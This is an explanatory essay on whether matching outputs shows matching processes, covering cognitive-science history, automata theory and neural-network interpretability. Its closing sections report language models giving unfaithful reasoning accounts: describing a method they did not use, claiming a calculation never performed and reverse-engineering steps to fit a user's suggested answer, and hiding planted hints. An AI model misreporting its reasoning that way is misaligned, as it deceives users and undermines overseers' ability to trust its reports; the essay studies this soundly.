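# Output equivalence and process equivalence: whether a matching result can replace the way it was produced

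## What is the difference between matching an output and matching a process?

Two systems are output equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs over a stated range. They are process equivalent when they reach their outputs in the same way, at a stated level of detail. Cognitive scientists needed the distinction when they began writing computer programs as models of human thinking, because a program can give the same answers as a person but reach them by different steps. Philosophers, statisticians and judges face the same problem whenever a result is correct but its origin is disputed.

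Two people can get the same output by different processes. Suppose one adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time, and the other puts n = 100 into the formula n(n+1)/2. Both get 5,050, and that answer alone doesn't show which method produced it. The adder needs 99 additions, and would need 199 to go up to 200, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving however large n is. The adder writes down running totals (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), while the other person writes only 101 and 10,100 before the answer. If the adder stops after the first 50 numbers, the last total is 1,275, the correct sum of 1 to 50. If the other person stops before halving, the last number is 10,100, twice the right answer. The methods also lead to different mistakes. An adder who skips 37 gets 5,013, an error that someone using the formula is very unlikely to make.

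### Function, algorithm and implementation

Both people compute the same function but use different algorithms. A function, in the mathematical sense, is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, and this one pairs 1 with 1, 2 with 3, 3 with 6 and 100 with 5,050. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that computes a function. The physical implementation is whatever carries out the steps, which for either algorithm could be a pencil, an abacus or a silicon chip.

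The neuroscientist David Marr turned this distinction into a scheme for studying the brain in his book *Vision* (1982). At the computational level, a researcher asks what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. At the level of representation and algorithm, the researcher asks how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The hardware level concerns the system's physical parts. Marr grouped encoding with the algorithm because a notation makes some steps easy and others hard. For example, multiplying a whole number by ten only requires writing one more zero in decimal notation, but it takes more work in Roman numerals.

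Cognitive scientists call the set of basic operations built into a system its architecture, which sits between the algorithm and the hardware. According to LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, researchers explain an algorithm by the architectural components that make it up, but only the architecture can be described in physical terms.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The standard terms "weak equivalence", for a match in behaviour, and "strong equivalence", for a match in the underlying processes as well, go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Psychological Explanation* (1968). Behaviourists had hoped to eliminate the immaterial mind by logically tying statements about mental states to statements about behaviour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor argued that one can reject both behaviourism and the immaterial mind. If mental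 processes are real causes inside a person, a machine could copy all of the person's behaviour without having the same causes inside.

Three short notes in the journal *Philosophy of Science* discussed the distinction. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg and the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh wrote the first in 1973, and the computer scientist Yorick Wilks wrote the second in 1974. Rosenberg and Mackintosh replied to Wilks that year in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. Their title adds a third term, "functional equivalence", to Fodor's "strong" and "weak" equivalence, and this third term has caused confusion elsewhere.

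In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller discusses fellow philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. An observer might guess that it computes (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, which would correctly predict 727 for 7 and 2,528 for 8. The programmer then reveals that the last step is really + (2n − n). Flanagan thought that both descriptions should count as good explanations of the computer's behaviour, since they are functionally equivalent. Buller answers that they are equivalent only in their inputs and outputs. They contradict each other about what happens inside the machine, because a machine that doubles n and then subtracts n passes through states that a machine that just adds n never enters.

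Buller defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs and if, in any system able to run both, their intermediate states correspond one-to-one and occur in the same order. The two ways of summing 1 to 100 are not strongly equivalent, because the nearly one hundred running totals in one cannot be matched one-to-one with the two intermediate states in the other.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set a stricter standard still, on which a model is strongly equivalent to a person only if it runs the same algorithm on the same architecture. In "Constraining Functional Architecture", a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1984) argues that there is no neutral way to describe an algorithm, because every algorithm presupposes some set of basic operations. For example, a good player of Twenty Questions halves the remaining candidates with each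 question. A machine that can only fetch a stored item by its name cannot run that strategy directly, since it has no basic operation for telling where a name falls in an ordering. A programmer can build the missing operation out of others, but Pylyshyn argues that the strategy then runs on the built-up machine, not the original one. An ordinary computer that reproduces a person's steps therefore proves little by itself, because its designers chose its basic operations mainly for commercial and technical reasons, and nobody has grounds to think that the mind uses the same ones.

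This standard requires the same steps but allows different materials. A correspondent asked the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad whether a mechanical arm made of a flexible tube with a sucker on the end would fail Pylyshyn's test even if it did everything a human arm does. In *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, Harnad (1996) replied that the match must be exact at the level of the program, including its internal states, but that the details of the hardware are irrelevant.

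### PARRY, the artificial paranoid

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, at Stanford, made the best-known early attempt to test a model of a mental process by its outputs. His program, PARRY, played a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview by teletype. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) starts from the theory that a person in a paranoid state searches what others say for signs of malice and responds to any sign with counterattack or withdrawal. Colby and his colleagues made the patient a fictional 28-year-old post office clerk who had quarrelled with a bookmaker and feared revenge from the underworld.

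The program scanned each sentence from the interviewer for words and phrases in a fixed order. It looked for hints that the patient was mentally ill, then for references to his delusions, then for sensitive topics such as his looks or his family, and then for topics only loosely connected with the delusions. What it found changed three numbers, which stood for fear, anger and mistrust and ran from 0 to 20. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and mistrust went up with either. Each rise in fear or anger followed the rule

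new level = old level + r × (20 − old level),

where r depended on the provocation. If r is one half, the same insult lifts anger from 0 to 10, or from 10 to 15. After each exchange anger fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05, so that one insult affected the tone of several later replies. The program then picked a reply, in most cases a ready-written sentence, according to the topic and the levels: hostile when anger was high, evasive when fear and mistrust were.

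PARRY understood very little English, and Colby and colleagues acknowledged that choosing to simulate a paranoid patient concealed this. When the program recognised nothing in a question, it could return to the subject of gangsters or racetracks, and a reader would take the lapse for the rigidity typical of paranoia. For example, one psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY answered that no one had any power over gangsters. In recorded comments, the psychiatrist called the reply a non sequitur, then suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

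For the tests, eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient whom hospital staff had diagnosed as paranoid. They did not know beforehand that one interviewee might be a program. Colby's team then posted pairs of transcripts to other experts and asked them which interview was with the machine. The question is a variant of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Colby gave the results in a draft book chapter, *Validation* (1974):

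| Judges | Program | Replies | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 | 20 |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 | 35 |
| Psychiatrists | RANDOM-PARRY | 69 | 34 | 35 |

All three groups did about as well as chance. With only 41 replies, though, the first result is compatible with a true success rate from 36 to 66 per cent. The judges also could not ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf conceded in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (1972) that the program would fail if the interviewers were experts in both psychiatry and computing.

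The last row of the table casts more doubt on the test. RANDOM-PARRY issued sentences from PARRY's stock at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. It did not search for malice or use fear or anger, so it lacked everything in PARRY that expressed the theory of paranoia. Psychiatrists still could not pick it out. Colby himself concluded that the test is weak if a model this poor passes. The judges' failure to spot PARRY therefore cannot count as evidence for the theory behind it.

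More detailed questions did separate the programs from the patients. When psychiatrists rated each reply on twelve scales, PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, and lower on delusions. RANDOM-PARRY differed from the patients even more on the first three of these. The best evidence that PARRY's inner workings mattered comes from comparing two versions of it. Judges found the version with higher and faster-rising emotions more paranoid than the patients, and the milder version less so, as the theory predicts. But the stronger version also expressed delusions about the Mafia, which the milder one did not, and those sentences may account for part of the difference.

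Colby's claims about process changed over these years. Colby and Hilf held that a simulation succeeds when its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real thing, and that a description of its mechanisms then gives a theoretical explanation of the process. A few months later, in the draft chapter *Analogy and Functional Equivalence* (1973), Colby used Fodor's terms to argue that tests of indistinguishability provide evidence only for weak equivalence. He pointed out that researchers can read a program's code but not the processes in a patient's head. His own data support the later position.

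### Which range, and which level of detail?

Either kind of equivalence means little unless its limits are stated. For outputs, the limit is the range of inputs. Flanagan's computer is output equivalent to a machine that repeats its input, as long as no input is above 5. The two ways of summing agree for every positive whole number, but if n is −3, the formula gives 3 and a program that counts up from 1 adds nothing and gives 0. Colby and colleagues included such a limit in their definition, under which two systems are equivalent in a particular situation and "in respect to specified dimensions". PARRY's situation was narrow, a short interview typed one sentence at a time, which the judge read afterwards.

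Whether two processes match depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, and changing the level can change which processes look alike. *Analogy and Functional Equivalence* compares three programs that turn the list A B C D into D C B A. The first steps down the list and puts each letter at the front of a new list. The second counts the letters and then copies them by position, starting from the end. The third moves the front letter across and then calls itself to handle the rest. Colby noted that the first two both use a loop, while the third does not. But the first and third build the same intermediate lists (A, then B A, then C B A), while the second builds D, then D C, then D C B. We can't say whether two of these programs "do the same thing" until someone specifies whether to compare their instructions or their intermediate lists.

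A description of a process can be too coarse or too fine, a point Pylyshyn takes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied people thinking aloud as they solved puzzles. If a single step in the model is "find the right move", the model leaves out how the problem is solved. If the steps are too small, each looks arbitrary because the description no longer shows the larger plan that determined it. Pylyshyn's rule is that a basic operation must contain no further steps of thought. Evidence of such steps proves that an operation is not basic, but a lack of evidence proves much less, since a better experiment may still find some. He admits that nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being basic.

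### Four reasons to care about the process

How much of a process has to match depends on what the result will be used for. *Validation* argues that PARRY only has to teach well if it is used to train young psychiatrists, but must meet a higher standard if it is meant to explain paranoia. Outside the laboratory, people also care how a result came about, for four reasons that are easy to confuse.

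One reason the process matters is that knowing it helps predict answers to new questions. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 and a pupil who can multiply give the same answers until someone asks for 13 × 14. A teacher who knows how each pupil produces answers knows what to expect then. If no question outside the table will ever come up, this reason doesn't apply.

How an output was produced also affects what it is evidence of. Suppose two neighbours report the same number plate to the police. The second report makes the number more certain if both neighbours read it off the car, but adds no evidence if the second neighbour copied it from the first, even though the report is the same and may well be correct.

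Sometimes a thing is defined partly by the process that produced it. If an exam candidate ticks the right box by guessing, most people would say the candidate did not know the answer, even if no later question exposes the guess, because the candidate got it right by luck.

Finally, some ways of getting a result are forbidden. If a sprinter has taken a banned drug, officials strike out the result of the 100 metres even though the recorded time is correct. Measuring the time more accurately would not help the sprinter.

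## Can outputs alone show which process produced them?

Outputs alone cannot prove which process produced them, because more than one process always fits. But they can rule some processes out, and an experimenter who already knows something about the system can sometimes rule out all but one. Mathematicians proved several of these limits between the 1930s and the 1950s, and psychologists later found similar ones in experiments on memory and attention.

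### What testing cannot settle

Testing a machine on some inputs does not determine its answers to the others. Flanagan's computer, with its sudden jump to 126, is one example of a general method. If a formula fits a machine's outputs for the inputs 1 to 1,000, it still fits after adding the term c(n−1)(n−2)…(n−1000). The term is zero for every tested input, and a suitable c makes the formula give any chosen value for 1,001. The problem disappears only when the range is small enough to test completely. For example, a machine that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and returns the remainder after division by 59 has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a full table of its answers determines the function over that range.

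Even the full table doesn't determine the algorithm. As Buller notes, if one procedure computes a function, indefinitely many others do too, and many of them are the original with useless steps added. Buller argues that we can't rule these out by preferring the simplest procedure, because that assumes the brain is efficient. In an experiment Buller cites, published in 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits and then asked whether a given digit had been on it. An efficient search would stop once it found the digit, but people took equally long wherever the digit was in the list, which suggests they went through the whole list every time.

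Even with the code of two programs, we cannot always settle the easier question of whether they are output equivalent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every question about the function a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a program Q that runs P and then returns 0, whatever Q's own input. If P stops, Q computes the same function as a program that simply returns 0. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything. A procedure that could always decide whether Q is equivalent to the program that simply returns 0 would therefore also decide whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

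Rice's theorem rules out a method for checking whether any two programs agree, but particular pairs may be easy to check. The two ways of summing 1 to n provably agree, because adding n + 1 to n(n+1)/2 gives (n+1)(n+2)/2, which is the formula's value for n + 1. The theorem also covers only properties of the function a program computes. Whether a program takes more than 1,000 steps on the input 100 is a property of its process, and anyone with the code can check it by running the program for 1,001 steps.

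### Machines with hidden states

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, asked what someone can learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its output. In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), he considered machines with a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the state and the button together determine the next state, so the same button can have different effects depending on what happened before.

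One of Moore's results resembles the uncertainty principle in physics, since a measurement can destroy the information that another measurement needs. The following machine has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lamp that lights only in state 4:

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

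Suppose the lamp is off and the experimenter wants to know whether the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing 0 separates state 1 from state 2, because the lamp comes on for 1 and stays off for 2. But states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, so no later press can show which of them the machine started in. Pressing 1 separates state 1 from state 3, but sends 1 and 2 to the same state. For every pair of states, some experiment distinguishes them, but no experiment on a single copy of the machine is sure to identify the starting state.

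Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have produced the same record. For example, a lamp that never lights looks the same as one that lights only after a particular sequence of 40 button presses, until someone enters that sequence.

If neither of two machines has more than n states, and the experimenter can reset both to their starting states, some sequence of at most 2n − 2 button presses will reveal any difference in their behaviour. For ten states and two buttons, the experimenter needs to try at most 2^18 = 262,144 sequences. Without a limit on the number of states, no number of tests could show that the machines always behave alike, and that limit has to come from knowledge of how they are built. Even a complete search reveals only how a machine behaves, because a machine with duplicate states behaves just like one without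 them.

### Serial and parallel processing

Psychologists have asked since the nineteenth century whether people process several items at once, in parallel, or one after another, serially. In *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (1971), the psychologist James Townsend investigated how far experiments can tell the two apart. He gave results for systems with exponential processing times, in which an item's chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long the system has already worked on it.

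One example of complete mimicry starts with a parallel machine that works on items A and B at the same time. It processes A at a rate of 3 per second and B at a rate of 1 per second, so A alone takes a third of a second on average and B takes one second. The first item to finish does so at the combined rate of 4 per second, and it is A with probability 3/4. The machine then continues processing the remaining item at that item's original rate.

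A serial machine works on one item at a time. It takes A first with probability 3/4, and handles whichever item it takes first at a rate of 4. It then handles the other item at that item's own rate, 3 for A or 1 for B. Let s be the time until the first item finishes and t the further time until the second does. For the order A then B, the probability densities are

parallel: 3e^(−3s) × e^(−s) × e^(−t) = 3e^(−4s) e^(−t)

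serial: 3/4 × 4e^(−4s) × e^(−t) = 3e^(−4s) e^(−t).

The densities for B then A match in the same way. Both machines take 1/4 + 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.08 seconds on average. More trials would not distinguish them, because every finishing order and finishing time has the same probability in both.

The serial machine is peculiar, however, because it works on B at a rate of 4 if B comes first and at a rate of 1 if B comes second. Anyone who assumes that an item takes equally long in either position can reject this machine, but that assumption is about the inside of the machine, and the finishing times do not prove it. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) also warns that a parallel machine's parts don't take turns just because a serial formula describes the machine perfectly. Two decades later, *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend,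 Yang and Burns, 2011) still called the two kinds of model "shockingly hard to tell apart".

### Anderson and the debate over mental images

The psychologist John Anderson made a similar argument about the form in which people store information, in "Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery" (1978). Psychologists disagreed at the time about whether people imagine a scene with something like a picture or with a set of statements about it. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found in 1971 that the larger the angle between two views, the longer people take to judge whether the drawings show the same object. This suggested to many readers that people turn a mental picture at a steady speed.

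Anderson showed how to build a rival to any theory that mental images are pictures. In the rival theory, the mind stores a unique list of statements in place of each picture. Wherever the original theory has the mind change one picture into another, the rival has it translate the list back into a picture, make the same change, and translate the result into statements. Both theories then predict the same response to every stimulus. They also predict the same response times if the rival's three operations together take as long as the original change. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not settle whether mental images are pictures or statements, although evidence from the brain might.

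Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in the *Psychological Review* in 1979. Hayes-Roth questioned whether the rival theories would be indistinguishable, since a proof that a translation exists doesn't show that a system could carry it out with the same effort and in the same time. Pylyshyn objected that matching input-output behavior is only weak equivalence, and that a theory whose predictions come from another theory explains little by itself.

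These replies weaken the rival theory but don't remove the problem. A program that stores an object as a list of coordinates can turn it through 180 degrees as quickly as through 10, so a theory based on statements needs the extra assumption that rotation happens in small steps to explain Shepard and Metzler's result. But a program that stores a picture can also redraw it at the new angle in one step, so the picture theory needs an extra assumption too, that mental pictures pass through the angles in between.

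### Milner's vending machine

Output equivalence can be stricter or looser, depending on what an observer may do and record. The computer scientist Robin Milner, who developed a mathematical theory of interacting systems, illustrated this with vending machines. In a simplified version of his example, two machines each sell tea and coffee for one coin. On the free-choice machine, a coin makes both buttons work and the customer picks one. On the hidden-choice machine, the coin triggers an internal choice that leaves only one button working.

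The only possible sales on either machine are "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so a list of completed sales can't show which machine produced it. But the tea button on the hidden-choice machine sometimes does nothing, so a customer who wants tea can tell the machines apart, as can an observer who also records which presses had no effect.

Milner's stricter standard is called bisimulation. Whenever either system can take a step, the other must be able to take the same step and reach a state from which the matching can continue. The vending machines fail this test because one offers both drinks after the coin is inserted, while the other never offers both at once. Computer scientists have since defined many standards that are stricter than matching records but weaker than bisimulation. All these standards are equivalent for Moore's machines, in which the current state and the button pressed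 determine what happens next. Even systems that satisfy bisimulation can use different algorithms, because it compares only the steps that an outsider can observe.

The judges who read PARRY's transcripts, and could not ask questions of their own, were in the position of someone reading the sales list.

### Experiments that break ties

Response times often distinguish algorithms as problems get harder. If someone takes twice as long to sum 1 to 200 as to sum 1 to 100, that person is probably adding the numbers one at a time, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes three operations in both cases.

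The same reasoning misled many psychologists who studied search. Sternberg found that response times rose in a straight line with the number of digits on the list, and he and many others took this as a sign of serial search. Townsend points out that a parallel process with limited capacity can produce the same line. Suppose a person can complete four comparisons a second in total and divides that capacity among all the digits not yet checked. One comparison finishes every quarter of a second on average, so n digits take n/4 seconds, as they would if the person checked them one by one at the same rate. A flat line is more informative than a rising one because it rules out an ordinary serial search, which takes longer for six items than for one.

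Buller adds that counting a procedure's steps predicts how long it takes only if steps of the same kind always take about the same time. If the same mental step could run on one kind of brain process today and a quite different kind tomorrow, a procedure with fewer steps might well take longer. He concludes that psychologists cannot choose between procedures without studying the brain processes that carry them out.

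Experiments that vary two factors at once give stronger evidence. Suppose a person must identify both A and B before responding, and the experimenter can dim either one. Dimming an item halves the rate at which the person processes it and doesn't affect the other. The average response times, in seconds, would be:

| Process | Both bright | A dim | B dim | Both dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial (A takes 1/3 s, B takes 1 s) | 1.333 | 1.667 | 2.333 | 2.667 |
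| Parallel (rates 3 and 1) | 1.083 | 1.267 | 2.048 | 2.167 |

In the serial process, dimming A adds a third of a second whether B is bright or dim. In the parallel process, it adds about 0.18 seconds when B is bright but only 0.12 when B is dim, because A often still finishes before a dim B does. Townsend reports a general proof that independent parallel processes show this shrinking effect when every item has to finish, and adds that a few arrangements that are more complicated can show it too.

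The unusual serial machine described earlier could still imitate the parallel one, but only if dimming B slowed its work on A from a rate of 4 to 3.5 and raised its chance of starting with A from 3/4 to 6/7, both before it had begun work on B. The experiment rules this out only if we assume that each factor affects only its own item. This assumption is much easier to defend than one about the whole process, because the experimenter can choose factors for which it is plausible.

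Another design fills the display with targets, so the person can respond after finding any one of them. If each target takes one second on average, a serial search takes one second on average however many there are. A parallel search of four targets at full speed averages a quarter of a second, because it ends when the first of the four is found. According to Townsend, results from this design mostly favoured parallel processing. A. H. C. van der Heijden used a search method with multiple targets in 1975. Thornton and Gilden later built a more rigorous procedure on it because they thought the usual methods could not make the necessary distinctions.

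Experimenters can also control how long people see each item. If five items appear together for 200 milliseconds, a serial process has only about 40 milliseconds for each, while a parallel process has the full 200 for every item. If the items instead appear one at a time for 200 milliseconds each, a serial process should do much better and a parallel process about the same. Townsend cites two studies, from 1969 and 1972, that used this method and found support for parallel processing.

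Errors are also useful because they add outputs that the rival models may not have been built to match. Buller denies that errors can be used to choose between models that already reproduce everything a person does, including mistakes. That is true by definition, but hardly any real model reproduces everything. A model of mental arithmetic that gets every sum right does not match a pupil who forgets to carry a one, so its author has to explain the mistake or give up the model. People can also describe their own steps, though their descriptions may be inaccurate.

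### Looking inside: the Clock and the Pizza

Researchers can read and change every number inside an artificial neural network, which lets them check how it produces its outputs in a way that experiments on people rarely allow. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, a task with 3,481 possible inputs. Many of the networks reached perfect accuracy and so gave identical answers, but the researchers found signs of at least two algorithms.

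Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock algorithm adds angles. With twelve hours, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre, from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints for 11 and 2 and for 9 and 4, which also add up to 1, fall on the same line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

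The Pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

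Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the networks apart. A network scores every possible answer and returns the one with the highest score. In the Clock algorithm, the score for answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. In the Pizza algorithm, the same score is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite positions. The two algorithms can therefore return the same answer with different margins. Distance irrelevance is a measure that is low if the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 in a typical Pizza network and 0.85 in a typical Clock network. The measure uses only the scores, so a fuller record of the outputs can reveal a difference that is not visible in the final answers.

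The other measure, which requires access to the network's internals, compares how the score responds to small changes in the positions of a and b. The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions, so changing either has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. The similarity was 99 per cent in the Pizza network and 33 per cent in the Clock network.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks with only some of their circles left. With one circle, the Pizza network was right only 32.8 per cent of the time, and it failed completely at particular distances between a and b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the Clock network. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula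 still accounted for about 75 per cent of it, so a fairly good fit is not enough reason to accept an explanation.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Transformers have a component called attention, which can multiply inputs together. As the team increased attention from zero, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Only about a third of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all.

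### Do the networks really use different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied the same kinds of network in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* and concluded that they share one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, though less sharply than a remainder would, and the groups together identify one. Clock and Pizza are then two ways of implementing this algorithm, much as two programs can search a maze in the same order but store the unexplored turnings differently.

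Later that year, largely the same team published *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the signals entering the neurons after the attention stage. A true Clock should place these signals on a ring. In both networks the signals formed a filled disc, as expected of a Pizza, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved that a ring cannot arise under certain conditions, which they report that trained networks almost always meet. They conclude that both designs implement the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

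This is a serious challenge to the claim that the Clock network adds angles. But the two networks' scores still depended on the distance between the inputs to very different degrees. One team also measured the signals at one stage inside the network, while the other mainly measured its final scores. Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on whether the pattern of scores counts as part of the algorithm or only the plan they share does. So even with complete access to the inside of a network, researchers still need to state the level of detail at which they are comparing algorithms.

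In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to make such comparisons without first working out what either network does. They call an account of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They alter parts of a network that don't affect the task, creating variants that should have the same interpretation. They then check whether the network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The two networks score 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as expected by chance.

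Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves but 0.01 against the counting procedures, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

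Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language model, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different internal circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why.

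For the language models, the test relied on those earlier studies to identify which parts matter, so it cannot yet replace the slow work of analyzing a network's internals. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 result that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Inspecting a network, like examining its outputs, may therefore not show which algorithm it uses.

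## Does a written account of the reasoning show how an answer was reached?

An explanation of an answer is also an output, so it can describe a good method without describing the one that produced the answer. Someone who added the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time could later justify 5,050 by writing out n(n+1)/2. The mathematics would be right, but the explanation would not describe what the person did. Researchers call an account faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. A faithful account can still contain wrong reasoning, as when a pupil writes down every step of a mistaken calculation.

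### People explaining their own choices

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen by the knit or the weave. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it.

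Nisbett and Wilson thought that such explanations come from common ideas about what makes a good reason. In another experiment, students read a job applicant's file and rated her. The files differed in details such as whether she had spilled coffee at an interview. The students were poor at reporting which details had influenced their ratings, except for their ratings of her intelligence. Their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never read the file, so the students seemed to have no inside knowledge of how they had reached their ratings.

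The stockings experiment is weaker evidence that any individual shopper was wrong about what influenced their choice. If position had no effect, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the far right, and about 21 did. Many who denied that position influenced them may therefore have been correct.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even when counting people who later said they had suspected something. The others gave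 reasons as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none.

This phenomenon, known as choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely explain a choice without any access to its causes, but not that they always do. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much more reliably when they say what they are attending to as they work than when they explain afterwards why they did something. A person who mutters "1, 3, 6, 10" while adding is reporting running totals, not theorising about causes. Timing matters for language models too, because they can write a chain of reasoning before an answer or an explanation after it.

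### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports what researchers found when they traced the internal activity of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one process estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

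A teacher would find nothing wrong with that explanation, since carrying the 1 does give 95. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums in a single pass. How far the explanation is false depends on the level of detail. The schoolbook method and Claude's own both get the last digit from 6 and 9, but Claude uses an estimate where a pupil would use the carry. Anthropic warns that its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions.

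The researchers then examined steps that Claude wrote before answering. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the internal activity showed it working out the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In one version of this problem, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its written steps to fit. In the square root problem, it kept to the right answer whatever the user suggested.

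### Planted hints

Researchers can change a suggestion and watch the answer without access to a model's internals, so they can do it on a large scale. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used this method on reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

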